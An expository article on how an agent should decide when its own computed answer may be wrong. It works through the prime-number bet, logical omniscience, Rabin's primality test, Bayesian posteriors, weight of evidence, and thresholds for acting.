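# Decision-making when one's own computed answer may be wrong

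## What does it mean to doubt an answer one has computed?

People and machines often act on calculations that nobody has verified, as when an engineer relies on a simulation or a shopper on mental arithmetic. A correct answer follows from information the agent already had, but the answer the agent computed may be wrong because the procedure that produced it, whether an algorithm, a device or a person's own reasoning, may have failed. How to model the chance of such a failure, and how that chance should affect the choice of action, are questions for decision theory, epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge), the theory of computation and epistemology.

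### The prime-number bet

The computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, imagine a player who is given a random odd number, n binary digits long, and asked whether it is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) or composite. A right guess earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns a certain $1. Standard game theory ignores the cost of computation, which implies that the player should work out the answer and give it, however long the number is. Halpern and Pass find this reasonable for short numbers. They expect most people to decline for long ones, because the cost of finding the answer, for instance by buying powerful enough computers, eventually exceeds the extra dollar that a right answer earns.

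*I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Pass (2011), has a version of the game with different stakes. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" wins $1. They again think that many people would pass on all but simple inputs, though what counts as simple varies from person to person. They stipulate that the player has no computer, because fast primality tests exist.

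Decision theorists describe a choice of this kind with a few standard notions. A state is a full description of how things might be, as far as the decision is concerned. Once the player holds a particular number, two states seem to matter: the number is prime, or it is composite. The agent gives each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and in this bet dollars will serve. The expected utility of an action is its utility in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and added up:

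EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(s) · u(s, a)

In the standard theory, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent should choose an action with the highest expected utility. Halpern and Pass's full definition also includes the agent's initial information (here, the number it received) and the resources used in computing, but the sum for expected utility works the same way.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure of its answer. In the $2 bet, the expected payoff of answering is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −$8.02. In the $1,000 bet, it is 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000, or $980.

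| | Right | Wrong | Declining | Answering when 50% sure | Answering when 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 bet | $2 | −$1,000 | $1 | −$499 | −$8.02 |
| $1,000 bet | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1 | $0 | $980 |

So an agent that is 99% sure should decline the $2 bet and take the $1,000 bet. This seems sensible, but under the standard theory the agent cannot be 99% sure.

### Why the standard theory leaves no room for the doubt

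The probability of a claim is the total probability of the states in which the claim is true. Because 91 equals 7 × 13, it is composite in every state that respects arithmetic, so the probability that 91 is prime must be 0. For 97, which is prime, the probability must be 1. The probability that a thousand-digit number is prime must also be 0 or 1, but nobody can tell at a glance which.

Answering correctly then always beats declining, and the theory always recommends it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) explain why this is odd in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. If the agent may choose a program after seeing the number, the best program does no work. It prints either "prime" or "not prime" and halts, but the agent has no way of telling which of these two programs is the best one.

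This result assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. The logician Jaakko Hintikka gave the assumption its name, and it follows from how logicians usually define knowledge. On that definition, an agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every state the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent knows p and knows that p implies q. Both are true in every state it considers possible, so q is too, and the agent knows q. Tautologies are true in every state, so the agent also knows all of them. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, point out that these two properties hold whichever states the agent considers possible.

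The same problem arises with probability. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that logically equivalent claims are true in exactly the same states and so must have the same probability, even if the agent cannot see that they are equivalent. Given the axioms of arithmetic, "this number is prime" is equivalent either to "0 = 0" or to "0 = 1". An agent that is certain the first equation is true and the second is false must therefore assign "this number is prime" a probability of either 1 or 0.

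Nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. The economist Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, remarks that his readers probably know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference but are unlikely to know all the theorems. He opens the paper with a complaint by Savage himself, from *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to follow the theory strictly, which Savage called "wasteful" whenever the computation costs more than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without ending in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty is entirely general and that π is only an example.

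Savage's complaint is about the effort that computing takes. Doubt about the result is a further problem, and it remains after the computation is finished. Suppose the person spends a week on the digit and arrives at a 7. A slip is quite likely in a calculation of that length, so a sensible person would bet less than everything on the 7. But under the standard theory, the probability of a 7 was already 0 or 1 before the week began, and the work cannot change it.

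People assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to mathematical facts they haven't worked out, and they don't find this confusing. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π and expects the reader to give each possible value a probability of about 1/10. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, ask whether the same digit is odd and give 1/2 as the intuitive probability. The two judgements are consistent, since five of the ten digits are odd.

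### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the world

Bloom and Demski define logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs or, put another way, about computations. An agent that doubts a computation already has the information that settles the answer, so it resolves the doubt by thinking more or better. Ordinary doubt is about facts that the agent's information leaves open, such as tomorrow's weather, and the agent resolves it by making observations.

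Two examples from Halpern and Pucella show the difference well because their numbers are so alike. Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. He may not examine it, so he has someone toss it and takes heads as a "Yes" to the question of whether it is double-headed. A double-headed coin always produces a "Yes", and a fair coin does so half the time. Alice runs a randomised test of whether a number is prime. A prime always produces a "Yes", and a composite number does so at most half the time.

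The standard theory can represent Bob's doubt. A state with a fair coin and a state with a double-headed coin are both consistent with everything he knows, and he can divide his probability between them. Alice, however, already has the number, and whether it is prime follows from the number itself. In Halpern and Pucella's terms, she knows the answer implicitly but not explicitly, where explicit knowledge is knowledge she can compute. The natural description of her doubt includes a state that contradicts arithmetic, because it says she considers two states possible, one where the number is prime and one where it is composite.

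*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* distinguishes three reasons why agents fall short of omniscience. An agent may be unaware of a concept and so unable to consider the question. It may lack the resources to compute the answer. Or it may have made a mistake in building its picture of the situation, for instance by including a state that a closer look would rule out. Unawareness plays no part in the prime-number bet, since the agent is already considering the question, but the other two reasons do. A simple test will show that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is, so an agent with no better test will leave open both the possibility that the larger number is prime and the possibility that it isn't.

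The standard theory can represent doubt about a procedure, but that alone does not let it represent doubt about the answer. It can give any probability to a chip having overheated or a coin toss having come out unluckily, because these are ordinary facts about the world. If a logically omniscient agent enters 91 into a device and the device prints "prime", however, the agent remains certain that 91 is composite and learns only that the device has failed. Doubt about a device leads to doubt about the answer only when the agent does not already know the answer, and the theory excludes such agents.

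### How a computed answer can be wrong

Some procedures allow errors by design. The test that Alice uses, which the computer scientist Michael Rabin published in 1980, picks a random number below n and checks whether the pair meets a certain condition. If it does, the test returns "No". This never happens when n is prime, and it happens for at least half of the possible picks when n is composite. A composite number therefore passes as prime with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 independent runs is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

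A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can be right on most inputs and wrong on others. Halpern and colleagues suggest that an agent in the bet might reasonably prefer a "quick-and-dirty" algorithm of this sort to a slow one that is always correct. Suppose the agent calls any number above 5 prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Up to 100, this rule is wrong only for 49, 77 and 91. Because the rule involves no randomness, running it again on 91 gives the same wrong answer.

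Programs and devices also fail to do what they are meant to do. Halpern and Pucella describe a robot whose sensor gives the correct distance to a wall half the time, a distance one unit too short a quarter of the time, and one unit too long otherwise. If the wall is 11 units away, one reading in four will lead the robot to conclude that it is within 10. Similarly, a pocket calculator that drops the last digits of a long number would mislead the player of the bet, because it would test a different number. Lipman mentions a more basic worry that the agent may not know whether its calculator can do the computation at all.

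Sometimes the procedure works but the agent misreads the output. For example, the screen shows "not prime" and a tired reader sees only "prime". Halpern and Pass's model can represent this with an output function, which records what the agent thinks a machine returns in a given state. The definition does not require this to match what the machine actually returns.

Finally, a run may exceed its time limit. The answer may still be correct, but it comes too late to be worth much. Halpern and Pass work with numbers below 2⁴⁰ and a hard deadline of 2²⁰ steps, about a million. A correct answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and missing the deadline subtracts 10. A correct but late answer is therefore worth 0, less than an immediate pass. Suppose the agent is certain that a machine's output is correct but thinks the machine has only a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. Running it then has an expected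 utility of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or about 6.7, which is still much more than the 1 from passing.

### Why an agent that must act cannot set the doubt aside

Unlike a mathematician who is unsure of a proof, someone facing a bet cannot leave the question open, because declining is also an action with a payoff. In an example from Lipman, an agent can take either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the rule in full. If it cares only about expected dollars, the second option is better exactly when the number is more likely composite than prime, so the agent needs some view of how likely that is to justify either choice. Lipman concludes that a model of such an agent has to treat the sum as random from the agent's point of view, even though it is mathematically fixed.

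An agent that treats every output as certain can lose money. Suppose its procedure is right on 99 numbers out of 100 and it plays the $2 bet on all of them. It wins $198 and loses $1,000, ending up $802 down, while declining every time would have earned it $100. An agent that treats every output as worthless would also decline the $1,000 bet all 100 times, earning $100 when answering would have earned $98,000. To do well in both bets, an agent must hold a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 and weigh it against the stakes.

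One can defend the standard theory as an account of ideal reasoners, who can tell from a number alone whether it is prime. That seems fair as far as it goes, since "composite" is the best answer to give about 91, whatever anyone believes. But the theory judges the answer without considering what the agent can compute, so an agent that cannot do the computation cannot follow it. Halpern and colleagues therefore let both the number's primality and the machine's running time vary from state to state, which means admitting impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime.

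## How likely is an answer to be right once the procedure has given it?

An agent that doubts its computed answers needs to know how much to doubt them, and the procedure's error rate alone is not enough to determine this. The error rate is the chance of a certain output when the claim is true, or when it is false. The agent already has the output and needs the probability that the claim is true. For example, if a test passes every prime and half of all composite numbers, a random odd number below 2⁴⁰ that passes has only about a 0.13 probability of being prime, though the error rate might suggest at least 1/2.

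Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the two quantities:

Pr(prime | "Yes") = Pr("Yes" | prime) × Pr(prime) / Pr("Yes")

The vertical bar means "given". Pr(prime) is the prior, the probability that the number is prime before the agent takes the output into account. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability afterwards. A "Yes" can come from a prime or from a composite number, so Pr("Yes") is the sum of two terms:

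Pr("Yes") = Pr("Yes" | prime) × Pr(prime) + Pr("Yes" | composite) × Pr(composite)

### Rabin's test, step by step

Alice's randomised test checks her number for a pattern in remainders that every prime has. For an odd number n, it works as follows.

1. Subtract 1 from n and keep halving until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2ᵛ × u, where u is odd.
2. Pick a number a at random between 2 and n − 2.
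3. Raise a to the power u, divide by n and keep the remainder. If it is 1 or n − 1, return "Yes".
4. Otherwise, square the remainder, divide by n again and keep the new remainder. Do this up to v − 1 times. If n − 1 turns up, return "Yes". If it never does, return "No".

For 97, n − 1 is 96, or 2⁵ × 3. If the pick is 5, 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 28. Repeated squaring gives 8, 64, 22 and 96, so the test returns "Yes". For 91, n − 1 is 90, or 2 × 45, which leaves no squaring to do. If the pick is 3, 3⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 27 and the test returns "No". If the pick is 10, 10⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 90 and the test returns "Yes", which is wrong.

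A "No" proves that the number is composite. If n is prime, aⁿ⁻¹ always leaves a remainder of 1 (Fermat's little theorem), and the repeated squaring leads towards aⁿ⁻¹. The only remainders whose squares leave 1 are then 1 and n − 1, so the sequence for a prime must either start at 1 or pass through n − 1. For 91, the pick 3 led to 27, and 27² is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1. So 27 is a third remainder whose square leaves 1, which cannot happen with a prime.

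A "Yes" does not prove that a number is prime, since a composite number can pass by luck. Halpern and Pucella use a bound of 1/2 on the chance of this, but *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* (Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues, 1988) puts it below 1/4 for every odd composite number. For 91, 16 of the 88 possible picks produce a false "Yes", or about 18%.

### From the error rate to the posterior

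The prior comes from how common primes are. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N (the natural logarithm of N) is prime. Near 2⁴⁰, that is about one in 28. Even numbers above 2 are all composite, so the share among odd numbers is double that, about one in 14, or 0.07. The textbook *Cryptography* derives the prior in the same way for the Solovay–Strassen test, another randomised test with an error bound of 1/2 per run.

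Of 10,000 random odd numbers below 2⁴⁰, about 700 are prime and 9,300 are composite. All 700 primes pass the test. If composite numbers pass as often as the bound of 1/2 allows, 4,650 of them also pass. Of the 5,350 numbers that get a "Yes", 700 are prime, or 13%. The "Yes" has nearly doubled the probability that a number is prime, from 7%, but the number is still much more likely to be composite.

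A second run on the numbers that passed keeps all the primes and halves the composites again, and each further run does the same.

| "Yes" answers in a row | Primes left | Composites left | Posterior for "prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 9,300 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 700 | 4,650 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 700 | 2,325 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 700 | 581 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 700 | 9 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 700 | 0.009 | 0.99999 |

"Prime" becomes the better guess only after four runs have all answered "Yes". The halving depends on the runs being independent. A fresh random pick for each run ensures this, unless a fault spoils every run in the same way. A single "No" brings the posterior probability that the number is prime to 0, however many "Yes" answers came before.

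These posteriors are lower limits, because the error rate is at most 1/2. With the bound of 1/4, each run counts as much as two runs with the bound of 1/2, so the posterior is at least 0.23 after one "Yes" and at least 0.99999 after ten.

### Why it matters where the number came from

Confusing the error rate with the probability of error is easy even for specialists. Beauchemin and colleagues discuss a popular belief about generating large primes for cryptography. The usual method is to draw random odd numbers until one passes k runs of Rabin's test. Since a composite number passes k runs with probability below 1/4ᵏ, many people conclude that the number so obtained is composite with probability below 1/4ᵏ. That does not follow. If p is the prior for "prime" and e is the chance that a composite number passes all k runs, Bayes' rule gives

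Pr(composite | k "Yes" answers) = e / (e + p/(1 − p))

When p is much smaller than e, this probability is close to 1. When a collection has so few primes, a number that has passed k runs is almost certainly a composite that passed by chance.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that if a billion primes were certified in this way, with 25 runs each, the expected number of mistakes would be less than one millionth. Multiplying a billion by 1/4²⁵ gives roughly that figure, but this counts only one composite for each certified number. The method usually tries many composites before it finds a prime, and each has its own chance of being declared prime. If the test failed on exactly a quarter of runs for every composite, and the prior probability that a candidate is prime were 0.07, the expected number of mistakes would be about 13 times as large.

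Knuth's claim is still true, because most composites pass far less often than the bound allows. For example, 42,799 (127 × 337) passes about 2% of runs, and 15,015, a product of small primes, never passes. High-risk numbers such as 79,003, which passes 24.8% of runs, are exceptions. Beauchemin and colleagues also prove that any composite which fools the test with more than a negligible probability is easy to factor. With 91, the failed run above reveals a factor, since 27 + 1 is 28, which shares the factor 7 with 91.

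For large random numbers, the test is wrong far less often in the typical case than in the worst case. *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test* (Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, 1993) shows that a random odd number of 600 binary digits that passes a single run is composite with probability at most 1/2⁷⁵. This is already a limit on the posterior the agent wants, because it takes the prior into account. However, the paper's general formula for a single run gives a limit above 1 at 40 binary digits, so it doesn't help with numbers of the size used here.

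Knowing more about the test can also remove the doubt entirely. The test correctly classifies every number up to 25 billion when the picks are 2, 5, 7 and 13, and a different set of four works up to about 1.1 trillion, just above 2⁴⁰. The posteriors in the table therefore apply to an agent that knows the bound of 1/2 and the share of primes, but nothing else about the test.

All of this assumes a random draw, as in the prime-number bet. An opponent who wanted the agent to lose could offer it only high-risk composites. The error rate per run would still be below 1/4, but every "Yes" would be wrong.

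### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Often nobody can say where a prior probability came from, so Halpern and Pucella look for a way to describe how strongly a "Yes" supports a claim without using a prior. They start from algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has a knowledge algorithm, which takes a claim and the agent's information and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows the claim if the algorithm returns "Yes".

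Algorithmic knowledge does not imply logical omniscience. The algorithm can return "Yes" for p and for "p implies q" but "?" for q, in which case the agent knows the first two but not the third. However, the definition does not require the algorithm to be correct. One that returned "Yes" to everything would give the agent algorithmic knowledge of every falsehood. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if its definite answers are always right.

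A randomised algorithm can answer the same question "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next, so there would be no fixed answer to whether Alice knows that her number is prime. Halpern and Pucella solve this by including the whole sequence of the algorithm's coin tosses in the description of the situation, which fixes the output. The chance of a "Yes" in a given state is then the total probability of the toss sequences that lead to one.

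They considered giving each statement a probability instead of a truth value, but they saw no clear way to work out the probability of "p and q". Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that p and q are independent, which is plainly wrong when q is the negation of p.

A randomised algorithm can still be sound. In Halpern and Pucella's example from computer security, an adversary intercepts encrypted messages and tries keys at random. When a key works, the adversary has the message, so a "Yes" is never wrong. Chance affects only how often the algorithm says "Yes". With 1,000 guesses among a million possible keys, and one key in use, their formula puts the chance of success below 0.2%. Rabin's test and Bob's coin toss are riskier because they sometimes return "Yes" to a false claim. Halpern and Pucella call such algorithms "almost sound". The question is what an agent learns from them.

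### Weight of evidence

Bob, who wants to find out whether his coin is double-headed, does not know how anyone chose it, so he has no prior to put into Bayes' rule. He can still compare how well each hypothesis predicts what he saw. Halpern and Pucella do this with a measure from the statisticians Glenn Shafer and Peter Walley, the weight of evidence:

w(ob, h) = μₕ(ob) / Σₕ′ μₕ′(ob)

The observation ob is here the procedure's output, and μₕ(ob) is the chance of that output if hypothesis h is true. The denominator sums over all the competing hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If Bob's coin lands heads, the weight for "double-headed" is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, and the weight for "fair" is 1/3. If it lands tails, the weights are 0 and 1, since a double-headed coin has no tails.

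Halpern and Pucella warn against reading the weights as probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With two simple hypotheses, like Bob's, the weight equals the posterior of an agent that began by thinking both equally likely. An agent with a different prior will reach a different posterior.

Halpern and Pucella's *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* gives an example in which the evidence strongly favors a hypothesis that is still very improbable. Someone draws a coin from a barrel that holds a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, tosses it 20 times and gets 20 heads. The weight of evidence for "double-headed" is 2²⁰/(2²⁰ + 1), or about 0.999999. But the probability that the coin is double-headed is only about 0.1%, because drawing a fair coin and getting 20 heads by luck is much more likely than drawing the double-headed coin. It would take about 30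 heads in a row to make the two hypotheses equally likely.

The same paper's rule for combining independent outputs is to multiply their weights for each hypothesis, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. Ten "Yes" answers from a test with weights 2/3 and 1/3 give 1,024/1,025 for "prime", or about 0.999. Combining a prior with the weights by this rule gives exactly the result of Bayes' rule.

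The statistician I. J. Good advocated a different measure, the logarithm of the ratio of μₕ(ob) to the chance of the same output if h is false. Like the weight, it needs no prior, and Halpern and Pucella prove that the two measures rank hypotheses and observations in the same order. They prefer the weight mainly because it works with more than two hypotheses. A number is either prime or composite, so there are only two hypotheses here and the choice of measure matters little.

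### When the error rate depends on the state

The formula for the weight assumes one error rate per hypothesis, which does not hold for the robot with the unreliable distance sensor. Suppose the question is whether the wall is at most 10 units away, and the robot answers "Yes" if the sensor reads 10 or less. Since a reading can be one unit off, how often the robot answers "Yes" depends on the wall's exact distance.

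| Actual distance | Is the wall within 10? | Chance of a "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | Yes | 1 |
| 10 | Yes | 3/4 |
| 11 | No | 1/4 |
| 12 or more | No | 0 |

Halpern and Pucella calculate the weight for every pairing of a state where the claim is true with a state where it is false. After a "Yes", pairing 10 with 11 gives a weight of 3/4 for "within 10". Pairing 9 with 11 gives 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5. Any pairing with 12 or more gives 1, because a "Yes" cannot occur in those states. The weight is therefore the interval from 3/4 to 1. After a "No", the interval is from 0 to 1/4.

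Composite numbers raise the same issue, since each has its own chance, m, of passing Rabin's test. A "Yes" gives "prime" a weight of 1/(1 + m). That weight is about 0.85 if the only alternative is 91, about 0.98 if it is 42,799, and 1 if it is 15,015. An agent that knows only that m is at most 1/2 can be sure the weight is at least 2/3. This assumes Alice doesn't know the number, although she has it in front of her.

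Repeated sensor readings also behave differently from repeated runs of Rabin's test. Suppose the robot knows that the wall is either 10 or 11 units away, and two independent readings give a "Yes" and a "No". The combined weights for 10 and 11 are proportional to 3/4 × 1/4 and 1/4 × 3/4. These are equal, so the two readings leave the robot's earlier probabilities unchanged. In Rabin's test, a "No" outweighs any number of "Yes" answers because only a "Yes" can be wrong.

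### What a procedure's reliability guarantees

An agent rarely knows the error rate in every state, but it may know limits that hold in all of them. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for a claim if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α whenever the claim is true and at most β whenever the claim is false. Such an algorithm misses a true claim with probability at most 1 − α. Rabin's test is (1, 1/2)-reliable for "prime", and the sensor is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable for "within 10".

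They prove that for an algorithm which always answers "Yes" or "No", a "Yes" gives the claim a weight of at least

α / (α + β)

provided that the agent has not already ruled the claim out and that α and β are not both 0. After a "No", the weight for the claim is at most (1 − α)/(2 − α − β), if the agent does not already know the claim and α and β are not both 1. The proof is short. Raising the chance of a "Yes" under the true hypothesis, or lowering it under the false one, can only increase the share that goes to the claim, so the worst case is where the two chances are exactly α and β.

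The bound for a "Yes" depends on the ratio of α to β. An algorithm that always returns "Yes" has α = 1 and β = 1. It never misses a true claim, but its "Yes" has a weight of 1/2, which favours neither side. An algorithm with α = 0.01 and β = 0.0001 misses nearly every true claim, but when it does return "Yes", the weight is at least 0.99.

Halpern and Pucella apply the bounds to two well-known classes of randomised algorithms, RP (random polynomial time) and BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time). Algorithms in both classes run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An RP algorithm is (1/2, 0)-reliable, and a BPP algorithm is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable.

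| | α | β | Weight for the claim after "Yes" | Weight for the claim after "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin's test for "prime" | 1 | 1/2 | at least 2/3 | 0 |
| RP algorithm | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | at most 1/3 |
| BPP algorithm | 3/4 | 1/4 | at least 3/4 | at most 1/4 |

A "Yes" from an RP algorithm is always correct, but a "No" may be wrong by chance. Rabin's test has this form when the question is whether a number is composite. Halpern and Pucella show that reversing the answers of an (α, β)-reliable algorithm makes it (1 − β, 1 − α)-reliable for the opposite claim, so a (1, 1/2)-reliable algorithm becomes (1/2, 0)-reliable. With a BPP algorithm, neither answer is certain, and a single run gives only moderate support for either one.

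### From evidence back to a probability

Halpern and Pucella avoid a prior on the input because in many applications they see no good source for one. A primality test should work for anyone, however they came by the number they are testing. They also mention intrusion-detection software, whose designers may know how often it raises the alarm for an intruder and for an ordinary user, but have no reasonable estimate of how likely a given user is to be an intruder. The weight of evidence can be calculated from those two alarm rates alone.

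Someone who does have a prior can add it at the end. If w is the weight for a claim and p is its prior, the posterior is

w × p / (w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p))

After one "Yes" from Rabin's test, with w = 2/3 and p = 0.07, the probability that the number is prime is again 0.13. After ten, with w = 1,024/1,025, it is 0.987. A rough prior is often enough. If the agent knows only that between 5% and 10% of the numbers it might receive are prime, the posterior after ten "Yes" answers is at least 0.98.

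An agent with no prior can use the formula in reverse to find how high the prior would have to be for the posterior to reach a given level. In Halpern and Pucella's example, a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm returns "Yes", and the posterior is at least 0.9 as long as the prior was at least 0.01. Ten "Yes" answers from Rabin's test provide about the same weight of evidence. After a single "Yes" from that test, the prior would have to be about 0.82 for the posterior to reach 0.9. The agent still has to judge whether the required prior is plausible, but that is easier than determining the prior itself.

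Halpern and Pucella also mention acting without priors, either on whichever hypothesis has more evidence or on one whose evidence exceeds some level, but they leave the study of such rules to future work. The barrel of coins and the prime-number bet are both reasons for caution. In the bet, after one "Yes" from a test that passes half of all composites, the evidence favours "prime" by 2/3 to 1/3. A player who answered "prime" on that basis, for random odd numbers below 2⁴⁰, would be wrong 87% of the time.

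## How likely must an answer be to be right before one acts on it?

How sure an agent must be before it answers depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose a right answer wins G, a wrong one loses L, and declining earns S for certain. If the agent's answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected payoff of pG − (1 − p)L. This is at least S when

p ≥ (S + L) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. In the $2 bet it is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. In the $1,000 bet it is 1,001/2,000, or 0.5005.

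Writing the condition in terms of odds shows why the two bets differ so much:

p / (1 − p) ≥ (S + L) / (G − S)

The right-hand fraction is the agent's loss from a wrong answer divided by its gain from a right one, both measured relative to declining. In the $2 bet the agent risks $1,001 to gain $1, so the odds that its answer is right must be at least 1,001 to 1. In the $1,000 bet it risks $1,001 to gain $999, so odds slightly better than even are enough.

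Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, give a general version of the threshold for any two actions whose payoffs depend on whether a claim is true. They intended it for agents that must act before a computer has finished a proof. Their program tests a claim by searching for a counterexample, so a long search that finds none is evidence that the claim is true. In 750 randomly generated problems, 30% of the claims were true. When a claim was false, the program had a 20% chance of getting through 40% of the search without finding a counterexample. If the program has found none by that point, the probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68.

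Horvitz and Klein then had the program sort its material before searching. Only 8% of false claims now survived the first 40% of the search, so the probability that a surviving claim was true rose to 0.84. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 should act on this result but not the earlier one, even though the program had covered the same share of the search in both cases.

### The two bets with a fallible test

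In the prime-number bet, the player can answer "prime" or "not prime", and the threshold applies to both answers. The player should decline whenever the probability of "prime" is between about 0.001 and 0.999 in the $2 bet, but only when it is between 0.4995 and 0.5005 in the $1,000 bet.

The table applies these limits to random odd numbers below 2⁴⁰, with a prior probability of 0.07 that a number is prime and a test that passes every prime and half of all composites. Each entry gives the best action and its expected payoff.

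| "Yes" answers in a row | Posterior for "prime" | $2 bet | $1,000 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | Decline, $1 | "Not prime", $860 |
| 1 | 0.13 | Decline, $1 | "Not prime", $738 |
| 2 | 0.23 | Decline, $1 | "Not prime", $537 |
| 3 | 0.38 | Decline, $1 | "Not prime", $248 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Decline, $1 | "Prime", $93 |
| 13 | 0.9984 | Decline, $1 | "Prime", $997 |
| 14 | 0.9992 | "Prime", $1.19 | "Prime", $998 |

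In the $2 bet, the player should answer "prime" only after 14 "Yes" answers. After 13, the probability that the number is composite is only 0.0016, but answering "prime" would earn only $0.38 on average. A single "No" makes "not prime" the right answer in both bets.

Testing longer numbers takes more runs because primes become rarer, but the number of runs grows slowly. Among odd numbers of a thousand decimal digits, about one in 1,150 is prime, and 21 "Yes" answers are enough for the $2 bet. Each doubling of a number's length roughly halves the share of primes, and one more run makes up for that.

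### Answering against the procedure's output

In the $1,000 bet, the player should say "not prime" after one to three "Yes" answers from the test. This looks paradoxical, because the player seems to be paying for advice and then doing the opposite.

But the player does take the "Yes" into account. It lowers the probability that the number is composite from 0.93 to 0.87 and the expected payoff of "not prime" from $860 to $738. The player still answers "not prime" because primes are so rare that most of the numbers that pass one run are composite. The player's answer combines the test result with the share of primes, and the two can favor different answers without either being mistaken.

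Switching at the fourth run is right for a player who takes the bound of 1/2 as the actual error rate. But most composites pass far less often than the bound allows. If they passed less than about 7.5% of runs on average, the player should answer "prime" after a single "Yes", and a player who knew more about the test would probably do so.

### Deciding without a prior

An agent without a prior has no posterior to compare with the threshold for acting. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* that if we know nothing about how a coin was chosen, the probability that it is double-headed could be anywhere between 0 and 1, even after it lands heads 100 times in a row.

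*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* suggests asking which priors would justify acting. In its example, a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable "Yes" raises a prior of 0.01 to a posterior of about 0.9, which the paper says may be enough assurance to act. Whether it is enough depends on the stakes, since 0.9 is ample for the $1,000 bet but far too low for the $2 bet.

Their method and the threshold together give the prior needed for a particular decision. The required prior odds are the threshold odds divided by α/β, the ratio of the two reliability figures. For their algorithm, α/β is 999, so the $2 bet requires prior odds of 1,001/999, or a prior of 0.5005. The $1,000 bet requires a prior of only about 0.001.

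The same calculation for repeated runs of the prime test gives the lowest priors at which "prime" is at least as good as declining:

| "Yes" answers in a row | Prior needed in the $2 bet | Prior needed in the $1,000 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

An agent can often use this table without settling on a single prior. If it knows only that between 5% and 10% of the numbers it might receive are prime, 15 "Yes" answers justify "prime" in the $2 bet for every prior in that range. The method does not help when the agent cannot rule out very low priors, for example because an opponent may be offering it only composites.

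### Acting on the weight of evidence alone

The prime-number bet can also test two rules that Halpern and Pucella left to future work, neither of which uses priors. One rule is to act on whichever hypothesis has more evidence. The other is to act on a hypothesis whose evidence exceeds a certain level.

Acting on whichever hypothesis has more evidence does badly in the $1,000 bet. After one "Yes", the weight for "prime" is 2/3, so the agent answers "prime". After a "No", it answers "not prime". If composites pass the test half the time, the agent earns an average of $70 per number. Always answering "not prime" without running the test would earn an average of $860.

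Requiring a higher weight helps, but the threshold probability is the wrong level to require. In the $2 bet, the weight for "prime" passes 0.999 after ten "Yes" answers, while the posterior is still 0.987. Answering then loses $10.83 on average, while declining gains $1. With a prior of 0.07, the agent would have to require a weight of about 0.99992 to decide correctly, and it needs the prior to calculate that figure.

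One advantage of the rule is that it can come with a guarantee for every number. Suppose the agent decides in advance to run the test ten times, answer "prime" if all ten runs return "Yes", and otherwise answer "not prime". It always earns $2 on a prime. On a composite it is wrong with probability at most 1/1,024, so it earns at least 2 − 1,002/1,024, or $1.02, on average. The plan therefore earns more on average than declining outright, however the number was chosen.

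But most of the profit on composites comes from runs that return a "No". With random odd numbers below 2⁴⁰, and composites that pass half the time, the plan earns $1.09 on average. Declining after ten "Yes" answers and answering "not prime" after any "No" would earn $1.93.

### Cautious rules for a range of probabilities

Even an agent with a definite prior may have a range of posteriors, because it knows only an upper limit on the error rate. If composites pass a primality test at most half the time, one "Yes" gives "prime" a weight between 2/3 and 1. With a prior of 0.07, the posterior is between 0.13 and 1.

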